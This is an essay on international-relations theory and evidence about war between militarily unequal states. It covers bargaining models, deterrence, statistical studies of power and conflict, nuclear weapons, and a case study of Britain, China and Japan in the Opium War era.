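# War and peace between states with very unequal military technology

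## Why very unequal states fight, and why they often do not

A capability gap between two states is a difference in military means so large that one side would very probably win a full-scale war. Such a gap existed between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a capability gap makes war more or less likely than parity, their term for roughly equal power. They want to explain stability, which here means only a low probability of war between two states. A small kingdom that is never invaded because it pays yearly tribute to a strong neighbour has a stable relation with that neighbour, however unfair the tribute.

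States sometimes fight even when one is much stronger, as Finland and the Soviet Union did after Finland refused Stalin's demands in 1939. But a wide gap also gives both sides a reason to avoid war. If both governments know who would win, the weaker one should concede and the stronger one has no need to fight. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made this argument in a passage quoted in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996): the much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to try.

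Organski's reasoning holds the stronger side's demand fixed. Powell points out that a state that grows stronger also demands more, and its neighbour has better reason to resist a large demand than a small one. Preponderance, a large superiority of one state over the other, therefore has opposing effects on the likelihood of war, so knowing who would win is not enough to predict whether there will be one.

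### What both sides lose by fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war takes lives and money from every side that fights. Both sides would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produced. To explain a war, we need to know why the two governments missed such a deal, and it isn't enough to say that one of them expected to gain by fighting.

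Suppose two states dispute a province worth 1. The strong side would win a war with probability 0.9, the winner would take the whole province, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.05 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to the strong side and 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the weak side. The strong side prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.85. The weak side prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.05, so the strong side can get up to 0.95. Any division that gives the strong side between 0.85 and 0.95 is therefore better than war for both sides, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *s* to *p* + *w*, where *p* is the strong side's chance of winning and *s* and *w* are the strong and weak sides' losses from the fighting, so its width is *s* + *w*.

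The outcome depends on how much of the province each side holds now. If the strong side already has 0.9 of it, neither side gains by fighting and the border stays put. If the strong side has only 0.5, it would gain more from war than from the present division, so its threat to fight is believable and it will demand more. (Powell calls a state in this position "dissatisfied", and in his model the danger of war comes from the gap between what a state holds and what it could take.) The weak side should then give up at least 0.35, and how much more it loses depends on who makes the offer. The strong side ends up with 0.95 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, as in Fearon's simplest version, and with 0.85 if the weak side makes the offer. With full information, the two sides avoid war in either case.

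Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a government that cares little about the province has a high cost of war even if its army would suffer little. A great power can be nearly certain of victory and still decide that a remote quarrel is not worth fighting over, while a small state fighting for its existence considers the same losses minor.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling everything on a battle, that the prize can be divided, and that each state acts as a single rational actor. Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge wildly and leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks both matter a good deal in practice.

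### Why the deal falls through

Governments know things about their own armies, plans and willingness to suffer that outsiders do not. Take the province again, and suppose the strong side thinks war is equally likely to cost the weak side 0.01 or 0.09. A weak side with the lower cost will accept any demand up to 0.91, and one with the higher cost will accept any demand up to 0.99. If the strong side demands 0.91, it gets 0.91 for certain. If it demands 0.99, it has an even chance of getting 0.99 and an even chance of a war worth 0.85 to it, which averages 0.92. A rational government will therefore run a fifty per cent risk of war for an average gain of 0.01. Fearon proves more generally that if the demanding side cannot learn the other's costs, and its own are not too high, its best demand carries some chance of war.

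A weak state's claim that it would fight hard carries no information, because a state that would in fact give way has every reason to say the same. To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public, and these steps themselves raise the danger of war.

Strength is as hard to communicate as resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and understood its own army better than the Russians did. But it could not share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to take Japanese boasts seriously and explaining the war plan would have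 spoiled it. The Tsar, sure that Japan would not dare to attack, made no real concessions, although much of the supposed gap in capability did not exist.

It is open to doubt how often secrets of this sort explain such disagreements. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which a government saw its opponent stand firm in a crisis and then lowered its estimate of its own chances of winning. Misjudgement may explain more of these disagreements than hidden information does.

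Private information also gives a weak state a reason to fight a war it expects to lose. By resisting despite heavy losses, a small people can gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, which may discourage the next attempt. Fearon's examples are the Finns against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia.

War can break out even when both sides agree on every estimate, because of a commitment problem. One side disbelieves a promise that would avert war, since the other will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Fearon's example is Finland's refusal in 1939 to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently wanted in order to protect Leningrad in a European war. The islands were not worth a war to the Finns, but they believed he would use the improved position to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Fearon claims only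 that Stalin's inability to bind himself may have led or contributed to the war. The example matters for very unequal states because a concession that further weakens the weaker side also makes the next demand harder to refuse.

A state starts a preventive war because it fears that the balance of power will be worse for it later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, because the rival cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest. The declining state may therefore choose war even if it does not expect to be attacked.

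A first-strike advantage also creates a commitment problem. Suppose the strong side would win with probability 0.95 if it attacked first but only 0.80 if the weak side did. The strong side now needs at least 0.90 of the province to refrain from attacking, and the weak side will let it have at most 0.85. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer many divisions to war if a third party could enforce them. This happens whenever the difference in the odds between striking first and being struck first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of moving first, he does not find them reasoning that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats arranged. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of divisions both sides would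 accept, which makes other kinds of mistakes more likely to lead to war.

The last explanation is that some prizes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not easily share. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing because states can usually offer money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When states cannot split a prize, the reason is usually domestic politics. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are a form of commitment problem.

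The bargaining account can help historians decide where to look for the causes of a war, but it does not predict particular wars very well. Most pairs of rival states have secrets and cannot bind themselves to agreements, yet most of them are at peace in any given year. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis rather than another ended in fighting is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

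### Threats, and the promises that go with them

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening punishment or by making the attack likely to fail. A state that keeps missiles aimed at an attacker's cities practises deterrence by punishment. A state that lines the only invasion route into its territory with artillery and mines practises deterrence by denial. John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2021), describes deterrence by denial as convincing an opponent that "he will not attain his goals on the battlefield".

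The two methods change different numbers in the example. Suppose the strong side holds 0.5 of the province, so that it would normally gain by fighting. If the weak side's fortifications cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5, war is worth only 0.45 and the attacker does better not to fight. If the fortifications are useless but the weak side can raise the attacker's cost from 0.05 to 0.5, war is worth 0.4 and the attacker again does better not to fight. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, similarly distinguishes denial, which mainly improves the defender's chance of stopping the attack, from punishment, which raises the attacker's costs.

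The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) observes that small states have favoured denial, which means deterring an attack by being able to make it fail. This is probably because a state too weak to defeat a full-scale attack may still match its opponent at one strait or mountain pass. Denial requires real strength at that spot. A token force meant only to trigger a larger response later is a tripwire, which deters by the threat of punishment.

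Nuclear weapons allow the most extreme punishment. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable nuclear damage in return. A missile submarine provides this capability if it can destroy the attacker's cities even after its own home bases are gone. In the terms of the example, the attacker's losses from war now exceed 1, the value of the whole prize, so even a state certain to win would lose more than it gained by fighting. Advocates of "minimum deterrence" in the 1950s concluded that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets could reply with 5,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) reports this view and attacks it as facile. Much depends on whether the smaller force would survive an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960)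 described a new approach to arms control that aimed to make retaliatory forces more secure and less in need of striking quickly to avoid their own destruction.

Strong states often want more than to be left in peace. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, means using threats to make another state change what it is doing or give something up. In June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied wishes, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left the Aosta Valley. The troops depended entirely on those supplies, and the pressure worked.

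Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state trying to deter another can lay a minefield and wait for the other side to decide whether to enter it. A state trying to compel another has to act first and set a deadline. It also has to specify how much compliance is enough, because "go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are."

A state that makes a threat must also give an assurance, which is a promise that the other state will not come to harm if it complies or stays peaceful. In Schelling's example, a guard tells an intruder, "One more step and I shoot." The threat works only if the intruder believes that the guard will hold fire if he stops. A state trying to deter another shows every day that it will keep this promise by not attacking. A state trying to compel another to "move back a mile" must also persuade it that no demand for a second mile will follow, and has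 little way to prove this in advance.

The stronger a coercing state is, the easier its threats are to believe, but the harder it is for the target to believe that complying will prevent the use of force. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that severe and fully credible threats can fail because the target does not believe this assurance. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), calls this an "assurance dilemma" because what a coercer does to strengthen its threats undermines its promise of restraint. This partly explains why a weak state sometimes refuses terms that look far better than defeat, since it may not believe that the stronger state will keep to them.

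### Submission and deterrence

Unequal states can stay at peace in two different ways. The weaker side may give up part of a province, a port, or control of its foreign policy, leaving the stronger side no further reason to attack. Or the weaker side may give up nothing, and the stronger side leaves it alone because the losses from an attack would outweigh the gains or the attack might fail. Since neither case produces a war, a list of wars does not distinguish between them.

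A state does not have to be the stronger side to deter another in this sense. When Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the West stayed out. Schelling writes that Western governments did not think the Soviet Union was stronger, or expect a war to hurt them more than it would hurt the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk.

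Peace through submission fails when the stronger side demands more than the weaker can bear, or when the weaker comes to expect a new demand after every concession. Peace through deterrence fails when the stronger side thinks it has found a way to avoid the harm the weaker threatens, or stops believing the weaker would inflict it. Both can operate at once between the same two states. The weaker may give up its distant claims but keep its own government because an invasion would do the stronger too much harm. Some unequal neighbours have no serious quarrel, so neither explanation is needed.

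Six questions help to tell these situations apart in a historical case:

1. How large was the gap? The answer includes what each government believed at the time, since Russia in 1904 bargained on a superiority that it did not have.
2. What did each side want? A strong state that already holds most of what it could win by force has little to fight for.
3. What harm could the weaker side do in return? This covers losses inflicted on an invading army as well as attacks on the stronger side's homeland.
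4. Was the gap growing or closing? A closing gap can tempt the leader to strike early, and a growing one can tempt the side that is falling behind.
5. Which threats and promises did the other side believe?
6. What happened? If there was a war, who started it, and over what demand? If there was none, did the weaker side give something up, or did the stronger side hold back from something it wanted?

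## What two centuries of data say about power gaps and war

The balance-of-power school expects the fewest wars between states of roughly equal strength. Its writers start from what a state dares to demand. Arnold Wolfers thought a balance that restrained every nation might preserve peace better in the long run than the supremacy of one nation, even one thought to be peace-loving. Quincy Wright expected a world of only two states to be very unstable unless the two were nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. John Mearsheimer holds that great powers live more peacefully the more equal they are.

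Organski, his co-author Jacek Kugler and the historian Geoffrey Blainey belong to the preponderance school, which expects the fewest wars when one side is clearly stronger. Organski argues that the weaker side will not fight in that situation and the stronger side does not need to. Blainey traces war to uncertainty about which side is stronger, and there is less uncertainty when the gap is large.

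Statistical studies had not settled the dispute by 1996, when Powell listed their results. Siverson and Tennefoss had found parity more peaceful, while Kim and Moul had each found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey had found that parity went with peace in the nineteenth century and preponderance did in the twentieth. Two other studies had found no significant relation, and Mansfield had found that war was least likely at both extremes and more likely in between.

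### Powell's model

One school stresses that the weaker side gives way more readily as the stronger side's advantage grows, and the other stresses that the stronger side demands more. Powell built a mathematical model to work out how the two effects combine.

Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A now holds a share *q* and B holds the rest. One of them proposes a new division. The other can accept, attack, or refuse and make a counteroffer. They alternate offers until one of them accepts or attacks. The old division stays in force while they bargain, and both value later benefits somewhat less than present ones.

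If either side attacks, A wins the whole territory with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Both governments know *p*, and striking first brings no advantage. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, where *a* and *b* are their losses from fighting. A is dissatisfied if *p* − *a* is larger than *q*, the share it already has. The two sides cannot both be dissatisfied, because their present shares add up to 1 and war is worth less than 1 to them combined.

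If each side also knows the other's cost, they never fight, because B offers a dissatisfied A exactly *p* − *a* and A takes it.

Powell then assumes that each state knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's, so B knows only the range in which A's cost lies. A low cost can represent a small expected loss or a strong will to fight. If B offers a share *x*, A attacks when *p* − *a* is more than *x* and accepts otherwise. As in Fearon's account, the side making the offer often does best by running some risk of war, so B offers less than the most determined opponent it might face would accept.

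Powell proves that a dissatisfied A never refuses a poor offer in order to haggle. B will not offer more than it takes to satisfy the toughest opponent it thinks it may still be facing. That opponent therefore has nothing to gain by waiting, and every further round of talks prolongs a division that it likes less than war. If A refuses an offer without attacking, B concludes that A is unwilling to fight and concedes nothing. The probability of war is therefore the probability that A finds B's offer too small.

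To put numbers on this, Powell takes a simple case in which both states value a gamble at its average and each thinks the other's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. B's best offer is then *p* − (1 − *b*)/2, unless A already has more than that, in which case B offers no change. Averaging over all the costs B might have, the probability of war is

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|² if |*p* − *q*| is at most 1/2, and 1/4 if it is larger.

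Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 but holds only half the territory. If B's cost of fighting is 0.6, it offers A a share of 0.7, and A attacks if its own cost is below 0.2, which happens one time in five. If B's cost is 0.2 or less, it offers nothing and runs a 40 per cent risk of war. The average over all possible costs is 24 per cent. The formula gives these results for other combinations:

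| A's chance of winning (*p*) | Share A holds now (*q*) | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Parity is perfectly safe in the first row but dangerous in the second, where B is as strong as A but holds only a tenth of the territory. A large superiority is safe if the stronger side already holds a share of the territory that matches its strength. War becomes more likely as the division of benefits moves away from what each side could expect to gain by force, until the curve flattens. It flattens once B has begun to make concessions, because a rise of 0.1 in A's chance of winning then leads B to offer exactly 0.1 more, and the two effects cancel out.

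The ceiling of one quarter depends on the assumption about costs, and a different assumption would change it. Powell's central result is that war has zero probability when the division of benefits closely matches the distribution of power. This holds whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, provided that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

How the states bargain determines whether the danger rises from there, and how fast. Powell compares his model with an unpublished 1992 model by Fearon, in which one state seizes something and the other can only accept the loss or fight. In Fearon's model, the distribution of power does not affect the probability of war. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman assumed that domestic politics sets the size of each state's demand, and found that dissatisfaction with the status quo did not affect the probability of war either.

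Powell's model also holds the distribution of power fixed and assumes that making one concession does not make the next demand harder to refuse. It therefore leaves out preventive war and the fear that kept Finland from handing over its islands in 1939. The model covers only the danger that arises when a state does not know how willing its opponent is to fight, so it omits the risks created by a growing or closing capability gap.

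### Why the early studies could disagree

Imagine one historian who studies unequal neighbours soon after a great war, when the victors have just redrawn the borders to suit themselves. The strong already hold most of what they could take, and preponderance looks peaceful. Another historian studies unequal neighbours a century later, when some states have industrialised and others have not but the borders are where they were. The strong now hold much less than they could take, and preponderance looks dangerous. Both may have measured power correctly. (Robert Gilpin explains the largest wars in a similar way, by the growing mismatch between power and an order that the last victor imposed.)

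Powell argues that the early studies measured each side's power but generally left out how satisfied each side was with what it had. If power and benefits are correlated, as one would expect, this omission biases the estimated effect of power. He suggests that this partly explains why the studies' results contradict each other. He had no remedy, because nobody had a good way to measure what the status quo was worth to a government.

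*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) distinguishes a state's military power from its political power, which is the share of benefits that existing institutions give it in peacetime. In the paper's simplest model, the two sides do not bargain, and a state attacks if its chance of winning exceeds its peacetime share by more than the cost of war. The probability of war therefore rises one for one with the mismatch between military and political power. Two states that are equal in both kinds of power are no more likely to fight than two states where one is stronger in both by the same proportion.

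The data cover 325 pairs of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2011. A state's military power is its share of the pair's soldiers, and its political power is its share of the pair's combined GDP. The mismatch is the gap between the two shares, so a country with 60 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the GDP has a mismatch of 0.2. In the basic estimate, the odds that a conflict begins in a given year are nearly nine times as high at the largest possible mismatch as at none. A mismatch of 0.2 corresponds to a rise in the yearly chance of conflict from roughly 5 to 7 per cent. The association holds with three different sets of control variables.

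These results fit Powell's argument, but the measures are rough. GDP is a poor measure of the benefits a state gets from a border or a treaty. A government that expects a war recruits more soldiers, so the danger of war may cause the mismatch as well as result from it. Herrera and colleagues call their findings illustrative correlations and leave the question of cause to later work.

### What happens when researchers compare pairs of states

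Most studies in this field list pairs of states and record, for each year, how unequal the two states were and whether they fought. Because wars are rare, many researchers instead count militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting.

A moderate advantage may do little to keep the peace. Weede (1976), in *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969*, argued that only an overwhelming superiority, of about ten to one, substantially reduces the risk of war. The study covered only neighbouring Asian states over twenty years, but longer records point in the same direction. Oneal and Russett, in *The Kantian Peace*, found that disputes between 1885 and 1992 were less likely when one side was predominant. Distance, democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations also made disputes less likely.

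Among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, war was more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly more powerful. But the imbalance of power mattered less than whether the two shared a border, had an alliance, had advanced economies or were democracies. The only factor that mattered less was whether the pair included a major power.

Great powers are a special case because they can reach one another and most of them have had something to quarrel about. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticizes earlier researchers for ignoring alliances and geography and for treating nuclear stand-offs like ordinary balances of power. After correcting for these problems, he finds very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. The pattern is similar for the European great powers between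 1648 and 1815, among whom war was most likely when a challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant power.

Moul's result applies to pairs of states that already have a dispute. It leaves out cases where a weak state gives way before a dispute begins or a strong state is content with what it holds. Parity could make disputes more likely to turn into wars without much affecting how many disputes arise.

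Equal and unequal pairs of states are also hard to compare because they differ in more than equality. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, borrows a model in which two places interact more the larger and closer together they are. He finds that size and distance predict conflict between states better than any other variable in statistical studies of pairs. Large states have more interests abroad and more means of fighting for them, and most research has not properly accounted for this.

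Unequal pairs of states still look more peaceful in Hegre's analysis when inequality is measured by the usual ratio of capabilities. But if one of two equally strong states doubles its strength, the pair becomes more unequal, which by itself should lower the risk of conflict, and also contains a more powerful state, which raises it. Hegre finds that the second effect is larger, so the risk rises when only one country becomes more powerful. When a state pulls ahead, this result is more relevant than the average peacefulness of pairs that have always been unequal.

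Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that parity has any effect on whether states fight. New states tend to appear in regional clusters, as they did in Latin America in the early nineteenth century and in Africa around 1960. Neighbours that become independent together start out about equally strong and develop under similar conditions, so their relative capabilities change very little. If new neighbours often fight, for example because their borders are unsettled, a researcher will find that equal states often fight, even if their equality does not cause the fighting.

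To test this, Gibler added several measures of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Each measure, on its own, eliminated the statistical relation between parity and the onset of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no relation between parity and war in the same period. Crediting a colleague, he notes that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weak do not fight, but it does not show that inequality is dangerous, since most pairs of states are unequal to begin with.

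Gibler's finding doesn't show what a sudden change, such as a technological breakthrough, would do. If relative capabilities have hardly moved for most pairs of states since those pairs came into existence, the record contains few examples of a state abruptly pulling ahead of its rival.

A state is strongest at home and loses strength as it sends its forces further away, which the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. If a country has ten times its rival's strength but loses four-fifths of it on the way, it arrives with only twice its rival's strength. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers who forget this gradient miss the real relation between relative power and conflict. It also reports that researchers still disagree on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off a dispute. The gradient is especially relevant to military technology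 because some inventions, such as steamships and long-range aircraft, mattered largely by making distance less of an obstacle.

### The trouble with the usual measure of power

Nearly all this research measures power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC). *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter in an online textbook, says it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use it. CINC averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers usually divide one side's score by the sum of both, which gives the capability ratio.

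Suppose one country has 20 per cent of the world's people and city dwellers, 15 per cent of its soldiers, 10 per cent of its steel and energy use, and 3 per cent of its military spending. Its score is 13 per cent. A second country has 2 per cent of the people, 4 per cent of the city dwellers and soldiers, 20 per cent of the steel and energy, and 10 per cent of the spending. Its score is 10 per cent. The index ranks the first country as the stronger, although the second spends more than three times as much on its forces and may have far better weapons.

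The index measures technology only indirectly, through industry and spending. Two countries with identical scores could differ widely in the range of their guns, the accuracy of their missiles or the quality of their intelligence. Because every component is a share of a world total, a country's score can change when other countries gain independence, even if its own army stays the same.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. They then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which uses the same underlying data but predicts outcomes about ten times as well. The figures for steel, population and military spending therefore contain a good deal of information that the ratio doesn't capture.

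The ratio may fail partly because of which disputes occur. Governments that expect to lose badly often give way before a dispute begins, so the disputes that remain are the ones whose outcomes are hard to foresee. The ratio might therefore do better at predicting the result of a full-scale war between two states picked at random. But researchers have used it to explain disputes, and its weakness there is serious.

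When Carroll and Kenkel used the new score to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, they reached a different conclusion from the original. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* reports that conflict is most likely when the state with fewer benefits has the preponderance of power. This is the dangerous combination in Powell's model, and it is better evidence for him than the correlations with troop numbers and GDP. However, the score still depends on the same list of national resources, so it cannot account for technology missing from those records.

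Measures of material resources also leave out how well a state uses them. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, examine the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, in which outmatched powers won or forced a stalemate. They attribute much of this success to doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to send forces where they are needed. Because they chose wars in which the weaker side did well, we cannot use these cases to estimate how often a material advantage fails. The cases do illustrate why a large material advantage may not amount to a capability gap.

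Even if researchers using a better index firmly established that large technological gaps prevent war, we could not tell from that finding whether weaker states were submitting or stronger states were holding back.

Together, these studies give some support to the idea that overwhelming superiority reduces open conflict, and somewhat more to the idea that the danger depends on what each side already has. They provide very little evidence about technology itself. Researchers looking only at CINC scores could miss a gap in one decisive technology, because it could arise without changing the scores much.

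### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Historians know fairly well which states had them and when, so researchers can compare pairs of states in which only one had them with pairs in which both or neither did.

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus found that militarized disputes and wars are both more likely when only one of two states has nuclear weapons. When both have them, the odds of war drop steeply, although smaller clashes continue. The higher risk of war under a one-sided nuclear advantage is what the balance-of-power school would expect.

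Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged both findings in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Very few pairs of states have both had the bomb, and standard lists count only one war between such a pair, the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan. With so few wars, an ordinary regression can produce implausibly large effects. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

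They also found that pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but not more war. They were not convinced that conventionally weaker states use the protection of nuclear weapons to harass stronger opponents. A better explanation seemed to be that states widen their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and so get into more quarrels. This agrees with Hegre's finding that power itself brings conflict, and with Powell's point that a stronger state asks for more.

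Bell and Miller have the better case on war, since the earlier estimates depend too heavily on a handful of events. But because wars are so rare, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The states that built nuclear weapons were also mostly large, well armed and already involved in serious rivalries, and statistical controls can only partly account for how they differed from other states.

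A yes-or-no record of who had the bomb also treats very different situations as the same. The Soviet Union in 1946 and Iraq in 2003 both count as non-nuclear states facing a nuclear one, but the United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1946 and thousands of nuclear weapons in 2003. The Soviet Union, unlike Iraq, also had a huge army within reach of Western Europe and was working on its own bomb.

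## Britain, China and Japan in the age of steam gunboats, 1839–1864

In the middle of the nineteenth century, neither China nor Japan had a navy that could match those of the Western powers. China, under the Qing dynasty, lost the First Opium War to Britain (1839–1842) and the Second to Britain and France (1856–1860). The wars are named after the drug that British merchants sold in China against Qing law. Japan, which the Tokugawa shoguns governed from Edo (now Tokyo), signed a treaty with the American commodore Matthew Perry in 1854 without a war. Both governments faced a very large gap at sea, so its size cannot by itself explain why China fought and Japan did not.

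### Ships, guns and losses

The Qing army had about 800,000 men on paper. According to an estimate in a Hoover Institution essay, 30 to 40 per cent of them had firearms, mostly matchlocks, which used a burning cord to light the powder. British and Indian infantry carried flintlocks, and a few units had new percussion muskets that worked in the rain. In May 1841, villagers at Sanyuanli, outside Guangzhou, surrounded a company of Indian soldiers whose wet flintlocks would not fire, and marines with percussion muskets had to rescue them.

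The gap was widest on the water, where British naval guns outranged the Chinese shore batteries. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company, was 184 feet long but needed only 6 feet of water. It carried two 32-pounder guns, four 6-pounders and a rocket launcher. In March 1841, it went with a small squadron up a winding channel between Macau and Guangzhou that the Chinese had thought too shallow for foreign ships. In three days the squadron took six forts and 105 guns, destroyed nine junks, and had three men wounded.

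Sailing warships still carried most of the heavy guns, but steamers towed them against wind and current. In the summer of 1842, steamers helped bring the fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal took grain north to Beijing. Steam thus allowed a navy to threaten a country's interior as well as its coast.

In February 1841, a British force of about 1,000 men and 12 ships captured the forts guarding the river below Guangzhou, along with some 500 guns. The British had five wounded, while more than 500 Chinese were killed or wounded. An 1847 report to the British government, cited by MIT Visualizing Cultures, counted 69 killed and 451 wounded on the British side over the whole war and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. The Chinese figure is uncertain, and another estimate gives about 3,100 killed. Disease killed far more British soldiers than the Qing army did, including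 several hundred on the island of Zhoushan in 1840 alone.

### What the emperor did not know

In 1839, the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium at Guangzhou. Britain wanted compensation, access to more ports and equal standing with the Qing government, while the Qing court wanted to stop the opium trade and keep foreign trade under its control.

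Lin wrote confidently on the eve of the war that the British would not attack. He seems to have thought that China could hurt them by cutting off trade, since he wrote to Queen Victoria that foreigners could not live without Chinese tea and rhubarb. Chinese commanders also underestimated how easily Britain could send reinforcements from its Asian colonies, according to the Hoover Institution.

Diplomatic missions in 1793 and 1816 had failed to open more ports, which helped to convince the British that only force would work, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures. *Merchants of War and Peace*, a history of the British traders in Guangzhou, finds arguments for war in most issues of their newspaper, the *Register*, from late 1834. In November 1839, the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, agreed with advisers who thought that two large warships, three cruisers and a few supply ships would be enough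 to win, according to the Hong Kong educational site Chiculture. Britain eventually used 37 ships and more than 19,000 troops. Both governments had expected an easier war, and the Qing had also wrongly expected to win.

The Chinese emperor remained ignorant of Britain's strength because his officials misled him. Britain, unlike Japan in 1904, had nothing to gain by hiding its strength, and anyone at the coast could see it once the fighting began. The war therefore only resembles one caused by private information.

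In *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China*, Lawson (2018) introduces and translates part of a history of the war by the Chinese scholar Mao Haijian. The court knew so little about British forces that it tended to blame each defeat on a cowardly or incompetent commander. Commanders could be executed for negligence, so they had a strong reason to lie, and their lies kept the court ignorant.

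Mao gives the example of the general Yishan, who paid the British six million yuan in May 1841 to leave Guangzhou. While the city was flying the white flag, Yishan reported that he had sunk a steamship and burned a three-masted warship. Nine days after the ceasefire, he wrote that British officers had taken off their hats, bowed to the city walls and begged for permission to trade. He described the ransom as the repayment of Chinese merchants' debts. The emperor believed him, allowed trade to resume and, on 28 July, ordered reinforcements to leave the coast to save money. The British captured the port of Xiamen a month later.

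Yishan received honours, and he recommended 554 others for rewards. Lin, who according to Mao had been honest about the most important things, was sentenced to exile. Qishan, another mostly honest official, was awaiting trial and would be sentenced to death.

In the bargaining model, fighting should correct a government's mistaken estimate of its chances. China's government took about two years to correct its estimate. It did so when the British captured Zhenjiang in July 1842 and brought their guns to Nanjing, because no general could disguise a loss that large.

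Ignorance in Beijing is only part of the explanation. In January 1841, Qishan and the British envoy Charles Elliot drafted a settlement that gave Britain Hong Kong and six million dollars. The emperor rejected it because it gave away too much. Palmerston also rejected it, because he thought Britain should get more. The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, 21 million dollars and trade at five ports. A better-informed emperor might have accepted the 1841 draft, but the British government would still have wanted more.

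### Why the settlement of 1842 did not last

The Treaty of Nanjing was the first of what the Chinese later called the unequal treaties. They typically limited the tariffs the weaker state could charge and gave foreigners extraterritoriality, meaning their own consuls, rather than local courts, tried them for crimes. Most also had a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically gave one foreign power any privilege that another obtained.

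Britain's most-favoured-nation clause made it harder for the Qing to secure lasting peace by making a concession. Even if Britain asked for nothing more, France or the United States might, and Britain would then share whatever they gained. The concessions also made the next demand easier to enforce, because a supplementary treaty of 1843 let Britain station a warship at each of the five treaty ports. Finland's leaders similarly feared in 1939 that concessions would make further demands easier to enforce.

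British merchants sold less in the new ports than they had hoped and blamed Qing obstruction. By 1854, Britain was asking to revise the treaty. It wanted access to the interior, a resident minister in Beijing and a legal opium trade.

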